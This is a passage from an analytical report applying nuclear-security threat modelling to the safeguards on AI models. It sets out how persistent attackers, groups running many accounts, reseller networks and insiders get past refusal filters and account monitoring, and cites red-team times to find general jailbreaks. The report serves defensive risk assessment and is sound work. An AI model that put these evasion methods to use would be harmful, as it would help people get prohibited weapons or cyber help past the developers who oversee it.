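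| 95 seconds | 35 seconds | 15 seconds late |
| 110 seconds | 20 seconds | 30 seconds late |

In a second example, a site improves its defence without faster guards. The raid takes 155 seconds, and the guards need 140 seconds to respond. Sensors at the perimeter will probably miss the attackers, who need only 100 more seconds once they are through the building door. The site adds cameras, so that guards can confirm an alarm, and obstacles that lengthen the raid to 240 seconds. An alarm at the door now leaves the guards 160 seconds to respond, and the course raises its rating of the defence from very low to very high. Of the 85 seconds the obstacles add, only the 60 that come after the door give the guards more time to respond to an alarm there.

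The US Department of Energy (DOE) uses the same comparison to define *Timely Response*, which depends on the attackers' task times and the responders' timelines, measured against the design basis threat. Guards who respond in time to one threat can therefore be too late for another whose attackers carry better tools.

The IAEA's guidance on evaluating physical protection separates the probability that guards reach the attackers before they finish from the probability that the guards then stop them. It calculates the probability of detection by multiplying the probability of sensing something by the probability of correctly judging what it is.

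An armed raid is a race between the attackers and the guards responding to them, so extra time during the raid hurts the attackers. A failed armed attack also tends to end with the attackers dead or in custody, which may be why the IAEA's form records persistence only for cyber attackers, who can fail and come back. The nearest physical equivalent is an employee who steals a little at a time. For a non-violent insider like this, Oak Ridge National Laboratory typically has analysts ignore the race and score only detection and assessment, assuming the thief will stop when confronted. The defender then has to estimate how many thefts the employee can commit before someone notices.

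### Repeated attempts from one account

Someone trying to get prohibited help from a model is in much the same position as that employee. They lose a few seconds when the model refuses, and they can try again unless the refusal has some further consequence.

Suppose that each attempt from one account succeeds with probability p, gets the account closed with probability d, or does neither. To succeed on the third attempt, the person must first make two attempts that do neither, which has probability (1 − p − d)², and then succeed, with probability p. Adding up the equivalent terms for every attempt from the first to the nth gives the chance of at least one success within n attempts:

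p/(p + d) × [1 − (1 − p − d)ⁿ]

The table uses p = 0.001, or an average of one success per thousand attempts, with three rates of account closure. All the numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real service.

| Attempts allowed | No closures (d = 0) | d = 0.001 | d = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 43.2% | 4.8% |
| No limit | 100% | 50% | 4.8% |

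Ten attempts barely distinguish the three services. After a thousand, the service that never closes accounts has probably failed, while the one with the highest closure rate has stopped getting worse. Its accounts last about 48 attempts on average, so a person with a year to spare is hardly more dangerous on one of them than a person with an afternoon. (Someone who can open another account starts again, which is a matter of organisation and money.)

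With unlimited attempts, the formula reduces to p/(p + d), so only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. The chance of success stays at or below 1 per cent, however long the attempts continue, only if closure is at least 99 times as likely as success on each attempt. A developer can reach that ratio with a better filter or stricter monitoring, but stricter monitoring also catches more people with legitimate questions.

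The developer may also be slow to close a flagged account. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that human review of flagged material is slow and hard to scale. Suppose monitoring flags the account at the same rate of 0.02, but the person can make another hundred attempts before a reviewer closes it. The ceiling rises from 4.8 per cent to about 14 per cent. As in the nuclear case, an alarm is useful only if someone acts on it before the attacker has finished, and here the reviewer has to do so instead of the guards.

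The model treats attempts as independent, as the earlier example of the imaginary filter did, but learning can change the result a good deal. If p began at 0.001 and doubled after every hundred attempts, the chance of success within 400 attempts, with no closures, would be about 78 per cent instead of 33. Differences between attackers lower the overall chance of success. If half of all attackers could never succeed and the other half had p = 0.002, the average would still be 0.001, but only 43 per cent of attackers would succeed within a thousand attempts, instead of 63. Someone who has failed nine hundred times is probably in the half that can't succeed.

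The model no longer applies once an attacker has a reusable bypass, because the next request may then be almost certain to succeed. Everyone who obtains the bypass benefits from a single long search.

### How long professional testers needed

Most published evidence on persistence comes from people paid by developers or governments to attack safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models from most of the leading developers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on that work, Davies reports how long the institute's team took to find general bypasses, which keep producing accurate, harmful answers over the many exchanges a harmful project needs. The talk is undated, but the latest model it mentions is GPT-5, from August 2025. The table compares its figures with those from two longer tests of Anthropic's safeguards.

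| What the testers attacked | Time spent | Testers | General bypass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier model (Davies) | about 10 minutes | AISI team | yes |
| A model released six months later (Davies) | over 7 hours | AISI team | yes |
| One model, biological misuse (Davies) | about 5 hours | AISI team | yes |
| The same model, other harms (Davies) | about 10 minutes | AISI team | yes |
| Recent models from several developers (Davies) | 30 minutes to 5 hours | AISI team | yes |
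| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (Frontier Model Forum) | thousands of hours | human testers | no |
| Claude Fable 5, before release (Anthropic) | thousands of hours in total | US government, AISI, private organisations, Anthropic staff | no |

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break an earlier model and a later one, from ten minutes to seven hours. However, the two times cover different activities. The team broke the earlier model with a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes measure how long it takes to reuse a bypass. The seven hours may include the search for a new one. Both activities take an attacker time, but once someone publishes a new bypass, others can reuse it without repeating the search.

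Davies calls hours a "pretty rough metric" and does not give the size of the team or the terms of its access, so seven hours could mean one person's working day or a whole group's. Davies attributes the improvement to deliberate investment by developers and much less to more capable models. In a competition that AISI ran with Grey Swan AI, more capable models were only slightly harder to break. Developers appear to have focused their effort on certain areas, which would explain why the same model could resist attack for five hours on biology and ten minutes elsewhere.

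Even with those uncertainties, the AISI figures show that the outcome depended on how much time the testers had. Their skill stayed roughly constant, but a safeguard that held against them in the first hour had failed by the end of the day. If an attacker description gives only expertise, a developer cannot tell which of these two results to plan for.

The Fable 5 result is much stronger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that nobody had found a general bypass by 30 June 2026, three weeks after the model's release. But a search can find nothing even if a bypass exists. Suppose the testers spent 2,000 hours, the least that "thousands" could mean, and were equally likely to find a bypass in any hour. At the 95 per cent confidence level, finding none is compatible with a rate as high as about one bypass per 670 hours. At that rate, an equally skilled person with 500 hours would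 have a 53 per cent chance of finding one. The true rate may be far lower, but the testing hours alone cannot show that.

Human hours may also become a worse measure of effort. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces general bypasses against the best-defended systems. An attacker who can automate the search needs computing time, which a limit based on a tester's working day would not measure.

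### The time budget behind a test

None of these tests comes with a stated assumption about how long a real attacker would keep trying. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have, including higher request limits, so that the results err on the side of caution. In the repeated-attempts model, a tester who can send ten times as many requests per hour can make an attacker's ten hours of attempts in one. This helps make up for a shorter test if the number of requests is what limits an attacker, but it doesn't give the tester the weeks an attacker could spend thinking about a refusal, reading what others have published or trying again after the developer has changed something.

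A tester's account may also stay open when an attacker's would be closed. The test then measures p with d at zero, which makes the whole system look weaker than it is. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (May 2025) summarises a method that could address this. It presents an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, for a hypothetical developer. The developer tests parts of the defence separately, combines the results to estimate how much the safeguards slow attackers down, and uses that estimate in a model of how far the delay discourages real misuse.

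That last step requires an assumption about how patient attackers are. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to ask experts for this assumption when estimating how attackers vary in ability, motive, resources and willingness to spend time getting round safeguards. Risk calculations have therefore started to include persistence, although the frameworks' descriptions of attackers mostly leave it out.

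Specifying attackers' average patience would not be enough, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that a hundred equally skilled people want prohibited help. Ninety give up after one hour, nine after eight hours and one after 500. If finding a bypass takes seven hours on average, with the same chance of success in every hour, about 19 people succeed, and 18 of them would have given up within a day. If the average rises to 700 hours, the expected number of successes falls to about 0.7, of which the one persistent person contributes 0.5. Strengthening the safeguard therefore removes most of the risk and leaves mainly the risk from persistent attackers. A developer with weak safeguards can reasonably ignore the rare patient attacker for now, but will have to consider that attacker once its safeguards are very good.

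Evidence on how patient real attackers are is thin. Zhang proposes that evaluators state an attacker's time horizon, including preparation, in one of five tiers that run from under 24 hours to six months or more. For physical attacks, Zhang draws on the American Terrorism Study, in which 272 of 1,360 cases had usable information about timing. About 5 per cent involved less than a day of planning, and one in five took no more than ten days. Zhang then divides the cases into quarters at 20, 95 and 285 days, which would put the middle case at about three months. (The same passage also gives 95 days as the top of the interquartile range, and both can't be right.)

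Seven hours is much shorter than any of these periods. An attacker twenty times slower than AISI's testers would need 140 hours, or three and a half weeks at 40 hours a week. That still fits into a three-month plan, provided the attacker can do it at all and keeps access to the service. The comparison is limited because terrorists who plan for three months do not spend all of that time on one obstacle, and the cases date from 1980 to 2016, before anyone could ask a chatbot for help. Zhang includes the short tiers partly because AI may shorten an attacker's timetable.

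For cyberattacks, Zhang uses the security company Mandiant's figures on how long intruders stay in a network before anyone detects them. The median in 2025 was 14 days, though about 12 per cent of intrusions lasted more than six months. Zhang acknowledges that these figures cover a different phase of an attack from the terrorism data. They reflect defenders' slowness more than intruders' patience, and suggest how long an attacker may have if nobody raises an alarm.

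### How fast developers repair a bypass

A developer can also respond to a bypass by repairing the safeguard, which stops everyone who uses that technique. Much as with guards responding to an intruder, the time from discovery to repair must be shorter than the time the attacker still needs to get the model's help. A repair may cut off an attacker partway through months of laboratory work that depend on the model's advice, but an attacker who needs only a single set of answers may have them all before the developer learns of the bypass.

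Few repair times are public. Davies describes working with OpenAI and Anthropic to fix several attacks but does not say how long the fixes took. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 with strong safeguards against cyber misuse. By 12 June the US government had learned that Amazon researchers could get the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite those safeguards, and it imposed export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and restored access on 1 July.

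Those 19 days are a poor estimate of a normal repair time, because they include a negotiation with the government and the company may have had the filter ready well before the controls ended. Ordinary users also could not exploit the bypass during the suspension, whereas a bypass in a model that stays in service remains open until the developer fixes it. The bypass was not a general one. Anthropic classed it as minor and found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. As a side effect of the repair, the new filter blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

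After the episode, Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately once it confirms a bypass of the most severe class, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock, and has opened a programme for researchers to submit possible cyber bypasses. These measures should shorten the time between a report and a response, but the announcement sets no deadline for less severe cases. They also depend on someone reporting the bypass, and an attacker who finds one has good reason to keep it secret.

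AISI's example safety case relies partly on fixing problems after release. The developer would keep estimating the risk through continued testing or a bounty programme, and would strengthen the safeguards or change the deployment if the risk became unacceptable. A safeguard that testers can break in seven hours might then still be enough, if the developer discovers each bypass quickly and attackers need weeks of help. The safeguard must hold for longer if the developer is slower to respond, just as a wall must delay intruders for longer if the guards are farther away.

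Quick repairs work less well against people who can wait. Zhang points out that a patient attacker can choose a favourable moment and learn from failed attempts, so may be ready when the next bypass appears. Davies expects more bypasses, having seen attackers develop more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress. A patient person can also wait for an open-weight model to reach the same capability.

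Anthropic's proposed severity scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, takes little account of attackers with plenty of time. One of its four criteria is how much human effort it takes to turn a bypass into an attack, and a technique that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low. This ranking makes sense for deciding which bypasses to repair first, since the easy ones will attract the most users. But someone with three months to work can easily make many retries, so the low score would understate the danger from that person.

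## Group size and organisation

A search that takes one person 500 hours takes ten people 50 hours each, if they can divide it cleanly. An attacker description that limits attackers' time but not their number therefore doesn't limit their total effort.

In an attack on AI safeguards, "group size" can mean several people sharing the work, one operator controlling many accounts, or specialists filling gaps in each other's knowledge. Nuclear rules deal mainly with people, and the US rule also specifies whether attackers can act as several teams at once. The IAEA counts the people who coordinate and support an attack as well as those who carry it out.

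### People who share the work

AISI's testers needed about seven hours to find a general bypass in one model. If the chance of finding it is the same in every hour, five equally skilled people working separately would need about an hour and a half on average. Real teams lose some of that gain when members repeat each other's attempts, though they can also tell each other what failed.

Adding people of equal expertise has much the same effect as adding time, so a developer could cover both by stating the attacker's effort in person-hours. The main difference is that a group is more likely to finish before the developer fixes the weakness. Ten people sharing 500 hours of work could find the weakness and collect their answers within a week or two, while a lone attacker might still be searching when the developer fixes it.

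Some work on AI security already considers group size. Zhang points out that RAND's categories of model thief include headcount, and that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, separates individuals from groups when it assesses biological misuse. Zhang proposes describing attackers with five tiers of organisation, each adding one structural property to the tier below.

| Tier | People | What the tier adds |
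|---|---|---|
| Siloed | 1 to 4 | nothing; everyone does everything |
| Group | about 4 to 12 | informal leadership |
| Specialized | 12 to 30 | defined roles |
| Structured | 30 to 100 | central command |
| Institutional | 100 or more | knowledge that outlasts individual members |

Anthropic's "relatively small teams" and Meta's "small cells" could fall into any of the lowest three tiers. If one member falls ill, a team of three has to stop laboratory work, while a team of 25 can probably continue.

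Zhang cites a 2008 study by Asal and Rethemeyer, which linked the size and connectedness of terrorist organisations to how many people they killed, to argue that organisation matters. The tiers draw on a typology that Kilberg applied to 254 cases from 1970 to 2007. Successful groups also attract recruits, so the killings may partly explain the size of the groups. This evidence is about terrorism in general and does little to show whether a bigger group is better at getting past a model's safeguards.

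### Several accounts under one control

In the earlier example of repeated attempts, a person with one account had a 4.8 per cent chance of ever succeeding before the developer closed it. Call this chance s. If the same person has k accounts and each one succeeds or fails independently, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − s)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

With s at 4.8 per cent and 20 accounts, this comes to about 62 per cent. Fifteen accounts are enough to push it above 50 per cent. Adding accounts therefore makes a safeguard that looked strong against one account fail more often than not, even though the filter, the monitoring and the person's skill are unchanged.

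Real accounts are not fully independent, because the same person uses them against the same filter. As with repeated attempts, learning raises the chance of success and differences between operators lower it. If half of all operators could never succeed and the other half had a 9.5 per cent chance with each account, operators with 20 accounts would succeed, on average, only 43 per cent of the time.

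The developer can lower the figure much further by recognising which accounts belong together. Suppose the operator uses the accounts one after another, and that each time the developer closes one, it has a probability q of identifying all the others and closing them too. To reach the next account, the operator must fail on the current one and the developer must miss the connection. The probability of both is r = (1 − s)(1 − q), and the chance of success with k accounts becomes:

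s × (1 − rᵏ)/(1 − r)

| Chance that one closure exposes the rest (q) | Success with 20 accounts | Success with unlimited accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | 100% |
| 10% | 32% | 33% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 100% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

Even a one-in-ten chance that the developer spots the connection between accounts roughly halves the risk from 20 of them. With that chance of detection, an operator who can replace accounts forever gains almost nothing by using more than 20. If the developer always finds the connection, using 20 accounts gives the operator no advantage over using one.

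That holds only if the reviewer closes accounts quickly. If a slow reviewer again leaves time for a hundred more attempts per account, 20 accounts running side by side make 2,000 attempts during the delay. Even if the reviewer then closes all 20 together, the operator will already have succeeded about 87 per cent of the time.

A safeguard that judges one conversation at a time isn't enough against an operator with many accounts, unless it almost never fails. The developer also has to compare conversations and accounts, work out which accounts share an operator, close those together and make replacements hard to get. But colleagues in a university laboratory may share a network, a payment card and an interest in pathogens, so a developer that closes connected accounts too readily would lock all of them out for one person's behaviour.

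### Account networks at Anthropic

The networks Anthropic has reported were far larger than 20 accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI laboratories used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models for distillation, which means training a weaker model on the output of a stronger one.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
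|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | no figure |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | hundreds |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| All three | over 16 million | about 24,000 |

The laboratories reached Claude through commercial services that resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time, and whenever Anthropic banned an account in these networks, a new one replaced it. An operator like that has no practical limit on its number of accounts, and the outcome depends on how often and how fast the developer links the accounts to each other.

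Anthropic responded by building tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts and tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters had used most. It also shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and authorities, and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation. The company attributes all three campaigns with high confidence and says it traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers.

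The announcement omits what share of such accounts the company finds, how long they operate before it closes them, and how often one closure leads to the rest, so nobody outside can estimate q from it. The totals average roughly 670 exchanges per account, and more than 3,400 for Moonshot if "hundreds" means fewer than a thousand. These accounts evidently lasted much longer than the 48 attempts in the invented example. One reason may be that each request looked harmless, so a filter that examined one conversation would have had nothing to block. Anthropic gives an example of a prompt that would seem benign on its own and became suspicious only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

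OpenAI has suggested testing how many accounts people can create undetected on a given budget, which would help estimate k. To estimate q, testers would have to run a known set of accounts, let the developer discover one, and record how many of the others it closed and how soon.

The account of the three campaigns comes from Anthropic, which competes with the accused laboratories and uses the same announcement to argue for export controls on chips. None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations. The account has some outside support. Anthropic says that in some cases industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms, and Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

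These networks were after training data, unlike the GTG-1002 campaign, in which Anthropic says a state-backed group used Claude for espionage, so they are limited evidence about weapons. Distillation takes an enormous number of answers, and that volume made the pattern visible. Someone who wants help with a weapon may need only a few hundred answers, and 20 accounts would be hard to notice in the total traffic, though each request is much more likely to trigger a filter. The case does show that operators can obtain thousands of accounts. Because resellers supply them to paying customers, the number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of people, and a description that limits the attacker to a "small team" does not limit how many accounts the team has.

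### Aum Shinrikyo's missing specialist

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the cult's biological weapons programme as the most extensive yet discovered outside a state. That programme appears to have harmed nobody, so it doesn't support the idea that larger groups are generally more dangerous.

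Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from a case study, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), *Aum Shinrikyo*, which draws on interviews with members, some of them on death row. (Bleek worked on the early stages of that research, so the two accounts are not independent.)

Danzig and colleagues recount that the cult Aum Shinrikyo grew from about 35 followers in 1986 to about 4,000 at the end of 1989. By 1995 it had about 10,000 followers and some two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, spent about $7 million on a failed election campaign in 1990, and the cult still had millions of dollars to spend on unconventional weapons.

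Very few of the 10,000 members knowingly worked on those weapons. Bleek estimates that roughly a dozen people personally carried out the crimes, while ordinary members staffed the production sites, often probably without knowing what they were for. The cult's total membership puts it in Zhang's highest tier, but the part that carried out the crimes was the size of an ordinary "group".

The cult did not lack educated people. Danzig and colleagues profile six leaders at the centre of its scientific work:

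- a physicist who had worked in research at a steel company
- a telecommunications engineer who left Japan's space agency after a month
- an agricultural engineer from the construction industry
- a graduate student in virology
- a newly qualified doctor
- a chemist with a master's degree

The virologist led the biological programme, which began in 1990, stopped for a time, and resumed in 1992. By 1993 the cult had tried several times to spread two biological agents. Bleek thinks the most likely reason these attempts failed is that the cult never had a dangerous form of either agent. He expects that it would have struggled at several later stages even if it had obtained one.

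None of the six had the experience the biological programme most needed. The virologist was not a microbiologist and had little practical knowledge of working with bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig told reporters, in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The chemical programme, which had a trained chemist, produced a weapon that killed people. The chemist may not fully account for the difference between the two programmes' results, because Danzig and colleagues also find many signs that chemical weapons are easier for such groups to make.

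The cult's organisation made the gap harder to fill. Asahara's inner circle did the main weapons work itself. Danzig and colleagues judge that this protected the secret but severely limited the skills the circle could draw on, and they expect other groups to face the same dilemma. The cult also preferred to make things itself that it could have obtained more efficiently elsewhere. Its strict hierarchy got the programmes started and funded, but left decisions to people badly placed to judge the science. Its leaders went ahead with attacks even though the cult's own tests had given little reason to think the material would work.

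*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) likewise stresses that the cult's biological program failed despite impressive resources, dedicated staff and high motivation. Because the cult was large, it had the premises, equipment and money to keep trying for years, and after many failures it produced a chemical weapon, but it still lacked a bacteriologist. As Bleek warns, one very strange cult is a weak basis for a general rule, but the case shows that a group can be large, rich and well educated and still lack the one skill it needs.

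The frameworks tend to measure skill by education, which can hide a group's inexperience in a particular field. Several of Aum's leaders had postgraduate training, so a developer judging them by their degrees would rate them well above novices. But they were closer to novices in bacteriology, and a model that answered practical questions could have helped them a great deal.

A model could also ease the cult's dilemma between secrecy and skill, because members can get advice from it without recruiting an outsider. In OpenAI's tests in August 2025, which Zhang summarises, the best models came within five percentage points of the company's estimate for human experts on tacit laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. A model that scores well on these tests still can't give a group hands-on practice, so Danzig's remark about a feel for the work still applies. But the more of a missing specialist's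 job a model can do, the less a group needs to grow, so developers should worry more about a group the size of Aum's inner dozen than one the size of its 10,000 followers.

The existing expertise wording can cover a gap like Aum's only if the developer grades the team field by field.

### Whether larger groups give themselves away

Each extra member of a group is another person who might reveal its plans. If each member independently has a 2 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 8 per cent in a group of four, 45 per cent in a group of thirty and 87 per cent in a group of a hundred. If leaks are that likely, large groups may be less of a threat than small ones, and a developer could reasonably leave them to the police.

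Aum's members were not independent of each other. When a follower who had witnessed the cover-up of an accidental death tried to leave in 1989, Asahara had him killed. One of the killers later fled with $1.5 million of the cult's money and asked to keep part of it in return for his silence. According to court testimony that Danzig and colleagues cite, Asahara always assigned several people to a crime so that they would watch one another. Taking part also made it harder to leave, because anyone who went to the police would have to confess their own role.

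Plenty of information about Aum got out anyway. Parents complained about the cult, a magazine ran a seven-part exposé, and after a lawyer who had opposed it disappeared with his family, relatives found an Aum badge in his flat. In 1993 neighbours reported a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, where members were spreading material from the biological programme. Bleek reports that the police took samples but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Post, Ruby and Shaw (2002) point out in *The Radical Group in Context* that the attack still surprised Japanese police and the world's intelligence services, even though the cult was neither unknown nor obscure.

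According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, the cult's leader, Asahara, learned on 18 March 1995 that a police raid was likely and ordered his followers to prepare the sarin, probably to create enough chaos to prevent the raid. The cult attacked two days later, and the police carried out the raids two days after that.

Even so, the cult's visibility set back its weapons work. After police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the cult feared a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, although the police knew nothing about them. Danzig and colleagues call the policing of Aum lax but conclude that occasional investigations, or merely the expectation of them, greatly hindered the weapons work. Large groups leave more evidence, which can slow them down, but stopping them depends on who collects that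 evidence and how quickly they act on it.

An AI developer is poorly placed to benefit from leaks about a group's plans, because worried parents and suspicious neighbours call the police, and the developer sees only accounts. It can rely on leaks only if the police investigate them and tell it which accounts to close. The developer can detect large account networks by their volume of traffic, but 20 accounts produce very little, and if one person controls them all, there is no accomplice who might leak the plan.

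## Inside help and authorised access

A single account that a developer has exempted from its filters can be more useful to an attacker than twenty ordinary ones. The nuclear documents list inside help as a separate attribute, and the IAEA has a dedicated guide, *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (NSS 8-G, Rev. 1, 2020).

### How the IAEA classifies insiders

The IAEA uses "insider" for anyone with authorised access who could commit or assist a criminal or "intentional unauthorized" act, and "insider adversary" for those who do. Here, "insider" means only those who do. An insider may hold a position at any level, and may be a contractor, vendor, first responder or visiting inspector.

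Insiders have at least one of three advantages over outsiders. Access lets them reach areas, equipment, computers or information. Authority lets them carry out operations or give orders. Knowledge of the site, which may be slight or expert, can help them defeat its protection. One of these may be enough, as in the IAEA's example of a headquarters manager with little access to the plant who could still issue a counterfeit order to deliver material elsewhere.

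The guide adds a category for unwitting insiders to the active and passive ones. It also predicts how some insiders would react if they were likely to be identified.

| Category | What the person does | If likely to be identified |
|---|---|---|
| Unwitting | helps without knowing it, for example by clicking a malicious link | has no malicious intent |
| Passive | only supplies information | would probably stop |
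| Active, non-violent | uses stealth or deceit, such as disabling an alarm or opening a door | would probably stop |
| Active, violent | does the same and is willing to use force against staff | no prediction |

An insider can choose the best moment, spread the steps over months and carry them out in an unexpected order, or do one small thing and wait to see whether anyone notices. The IAEA therefore warns that the timelines analysts use to assess armed raids may not be relevant to insiders.

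The main way to limit insiders is to divide up areas, duties, working hours and information so that no one person is likely to have enough of them to complete a malicious act. That defence assumes a single insider, so collusion needs its own analysis. An employee and an outsider working together have attributes that neither has alone. For example, the employee could open a door for an outsider who brings tools and more people. The IAEA wants operators to test their defences against such pairs where they are credible.

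Collusion between insiders is harder to analyse because there are so many combinations. A site with 20 different jobs has 190 possible pairs of jobs and 1,140 groups of three. The IAEA suggests that operators evaluate the measures that make collusion difficult, such as surveillance and the division of duties, instead of writing a scenario for every combination.

### The counterparts at an AI developer

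Some of a developer's staff and contractors can use a model without its safeguards or change the safeguards for everyone else. Authorised-access users are customers to whom the developer has given a model with some safeguards reduced or removed. An outsider may also get into a legitimate user's account, which makes the owner an unwitting helper. The IAEA's categories fit all these people fairly well.

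| IAEA category | Example at an AI developer or its customer |
|---|---|
| Access | an engineer who can query the model with no filters |
| Authority | an employee who can approve exemptions; a customer's administrator who decides which colleagues get access |
| Knowledge | a reviewer who knows which requests raise an alert |
| Unwitting | a vetted customer whose account an outsider is using |
| Passive | a reviewer who tells an outsider how soon anyone looks at flagged accounts |
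| Active | an employee who dismisses an alert or exempts an accomplice |

None of these people needs to know any biology or be good at getting past filters. Violence has no obvious equivalent in AI misuse. But the IAEA also advises that response procedures should assume that someone involved in the response could be the adversary, and this applies directly to AI developers. A developer that relies on human reviewers to close flagged accounts has to consider that a reviewer might protect one of them.

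### Programmes that reduce safeguards for vetted users

Filters that stop attackers also stop people defending computer systems, since both look for weaknesses. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had found that frontier models often refused their requests. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded by reducing safeguards for customers they have vetted.

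Anthropic sells essentially one model under two names. In June, Fortune (2026) described Claude Mythos 5 as a version of Claude Fable 5 without some safeguards, and reported that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through the invitation-only Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the later Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also share an underlying model. The two products therefore differ, for misuse purposes, in who the customer is and which safeguards apply.

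Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's guide to its equivalent, Daybreak, describe the tiers through which customers now get access to less restricted cyber capabilities. The higher tiers permit penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | individuals and organisations | incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | identity or business verification; account security |
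| Anthropic, Red Team Access | organisations, up to 75 users | penetration testing, developing attack tools | evidence of security work; background checks; controlled devices |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | organisations, up to 25 users | testing critical infrastructure such as power grids | the same security controls and more; in-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | individuals and organisations | defensive work | identity checks; a physical security key for individuals |
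| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | organisations | penetration testing, developing attack tools | separate approval; stronger verification |

No tier removes every safeguard. Anthropic's programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so a security tester who asks about pathogens meets the same filters as anyone else. OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on its Astra model for Blue users. After approval, a customer's administrator still has to enable reduced refusals.

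The companies have separate access programmes for biology. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things. Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program, and its *Made with Fable 5.1* mentions a biology access programme that it set up with the US government. These programmes matter more for the biological thresholds than the cyber tiers do, though the companies have published much more about the cyber tiers.

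The IAEA separates checking who someone is from judging whether to trust them. Its trustworthiness assessment covers debts, grievances, extreme beliefs and anything else that could expose a person to blackmail, and the employer repeats it during employment. An individual applying for Anthropic's Defense Access shows a passport or similar document, describes their security work and accepts the terms, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. These steps establish identity but reveal little about intent. Background checks first come in at the Red Team Access level, where the organisation attests that it has them in place.

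On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user, so a firm's bookkeeper gets the same reduced cyber safeguards as its security staff. Administrators on other plans can limit access to particular groups, and Anthropic advises them to exclude anyone who doesn't need it. At the two higher tiers, they can add only members of the team named in the application.

The caps on users matter because each person adds some risk. Suppose each authorised person has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of misusing the access or losing control of it. An organisation with 25 users has about a 2.5 per cent chance of at least one such case in a year, and one with 75 users has about a 7 per cent chance. Across 200 organisations with 25 users each, at least one case a year would be almost certain. A cap per organisation limits the damage one customer can do, but the total risk also depends on how many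 customers the developer approves.

Access can spread further when customers use the model to serve their own clients. Anthropic approves some services in which a security firm's staff use the model and the client receives only the finished work, but it does not yet accept products whose users can prompt the model directly. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that participating companies can offer clients products that run on the models. In the article, OpenAI acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards "carry risks beyond standard model usage, whether from misuse or misalignment".

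Both companies rely on monitoring to catch what the entry checks miss. Anthropic by default keeps the data of everyone in its cyber programme so that it can look for misuse, but organisations already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption for internal use. For now, only those exempt organisations can join through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that doesn't yet support human review of automated flags. Anthropic has presumably judged them trustworthy, but if it is wrong about one of them, it has less evidence with which to discover the mistake.

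### An expert with full safeguards and a novice without them

In an invented example comparing expertise and access, an expert has a 10 per cent chance of carrying out a biological attack without the model and 20 per cent with its full help. A novice has no chance without the model and a 2 per cent chance with that help. Against full safeguards, the expert has a 5 per cent chance of getting the help and the novice 1 per cent. With an exempt account, each has a 90 per cent chance rather than certainty, because the model itself may still refuse.

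Multiplying the chance of getting help by the difference the help makes gives the amount the model adds to the chance of an attack:

| | Full safeguards | Exempt account |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.5 percentage points | 9 percentage points |
| Novice | 0.02 percentage points | 1.8 percentage points |

Of the risk that safeguards can affect, the exempt novice accounts for more than three times as much as the expert facing full safeguards. The expert is still more dangerous overall, with a 10.5 per cent chance of an attack against the novice's 1.8 per cent, but 10 of those 10.5 points don't depend on the model, so no safeguard on it can remove them. A developer that ranked the two by expertise would put them in the wrong order and might improve the filter, which doesn't cover the novice's account.

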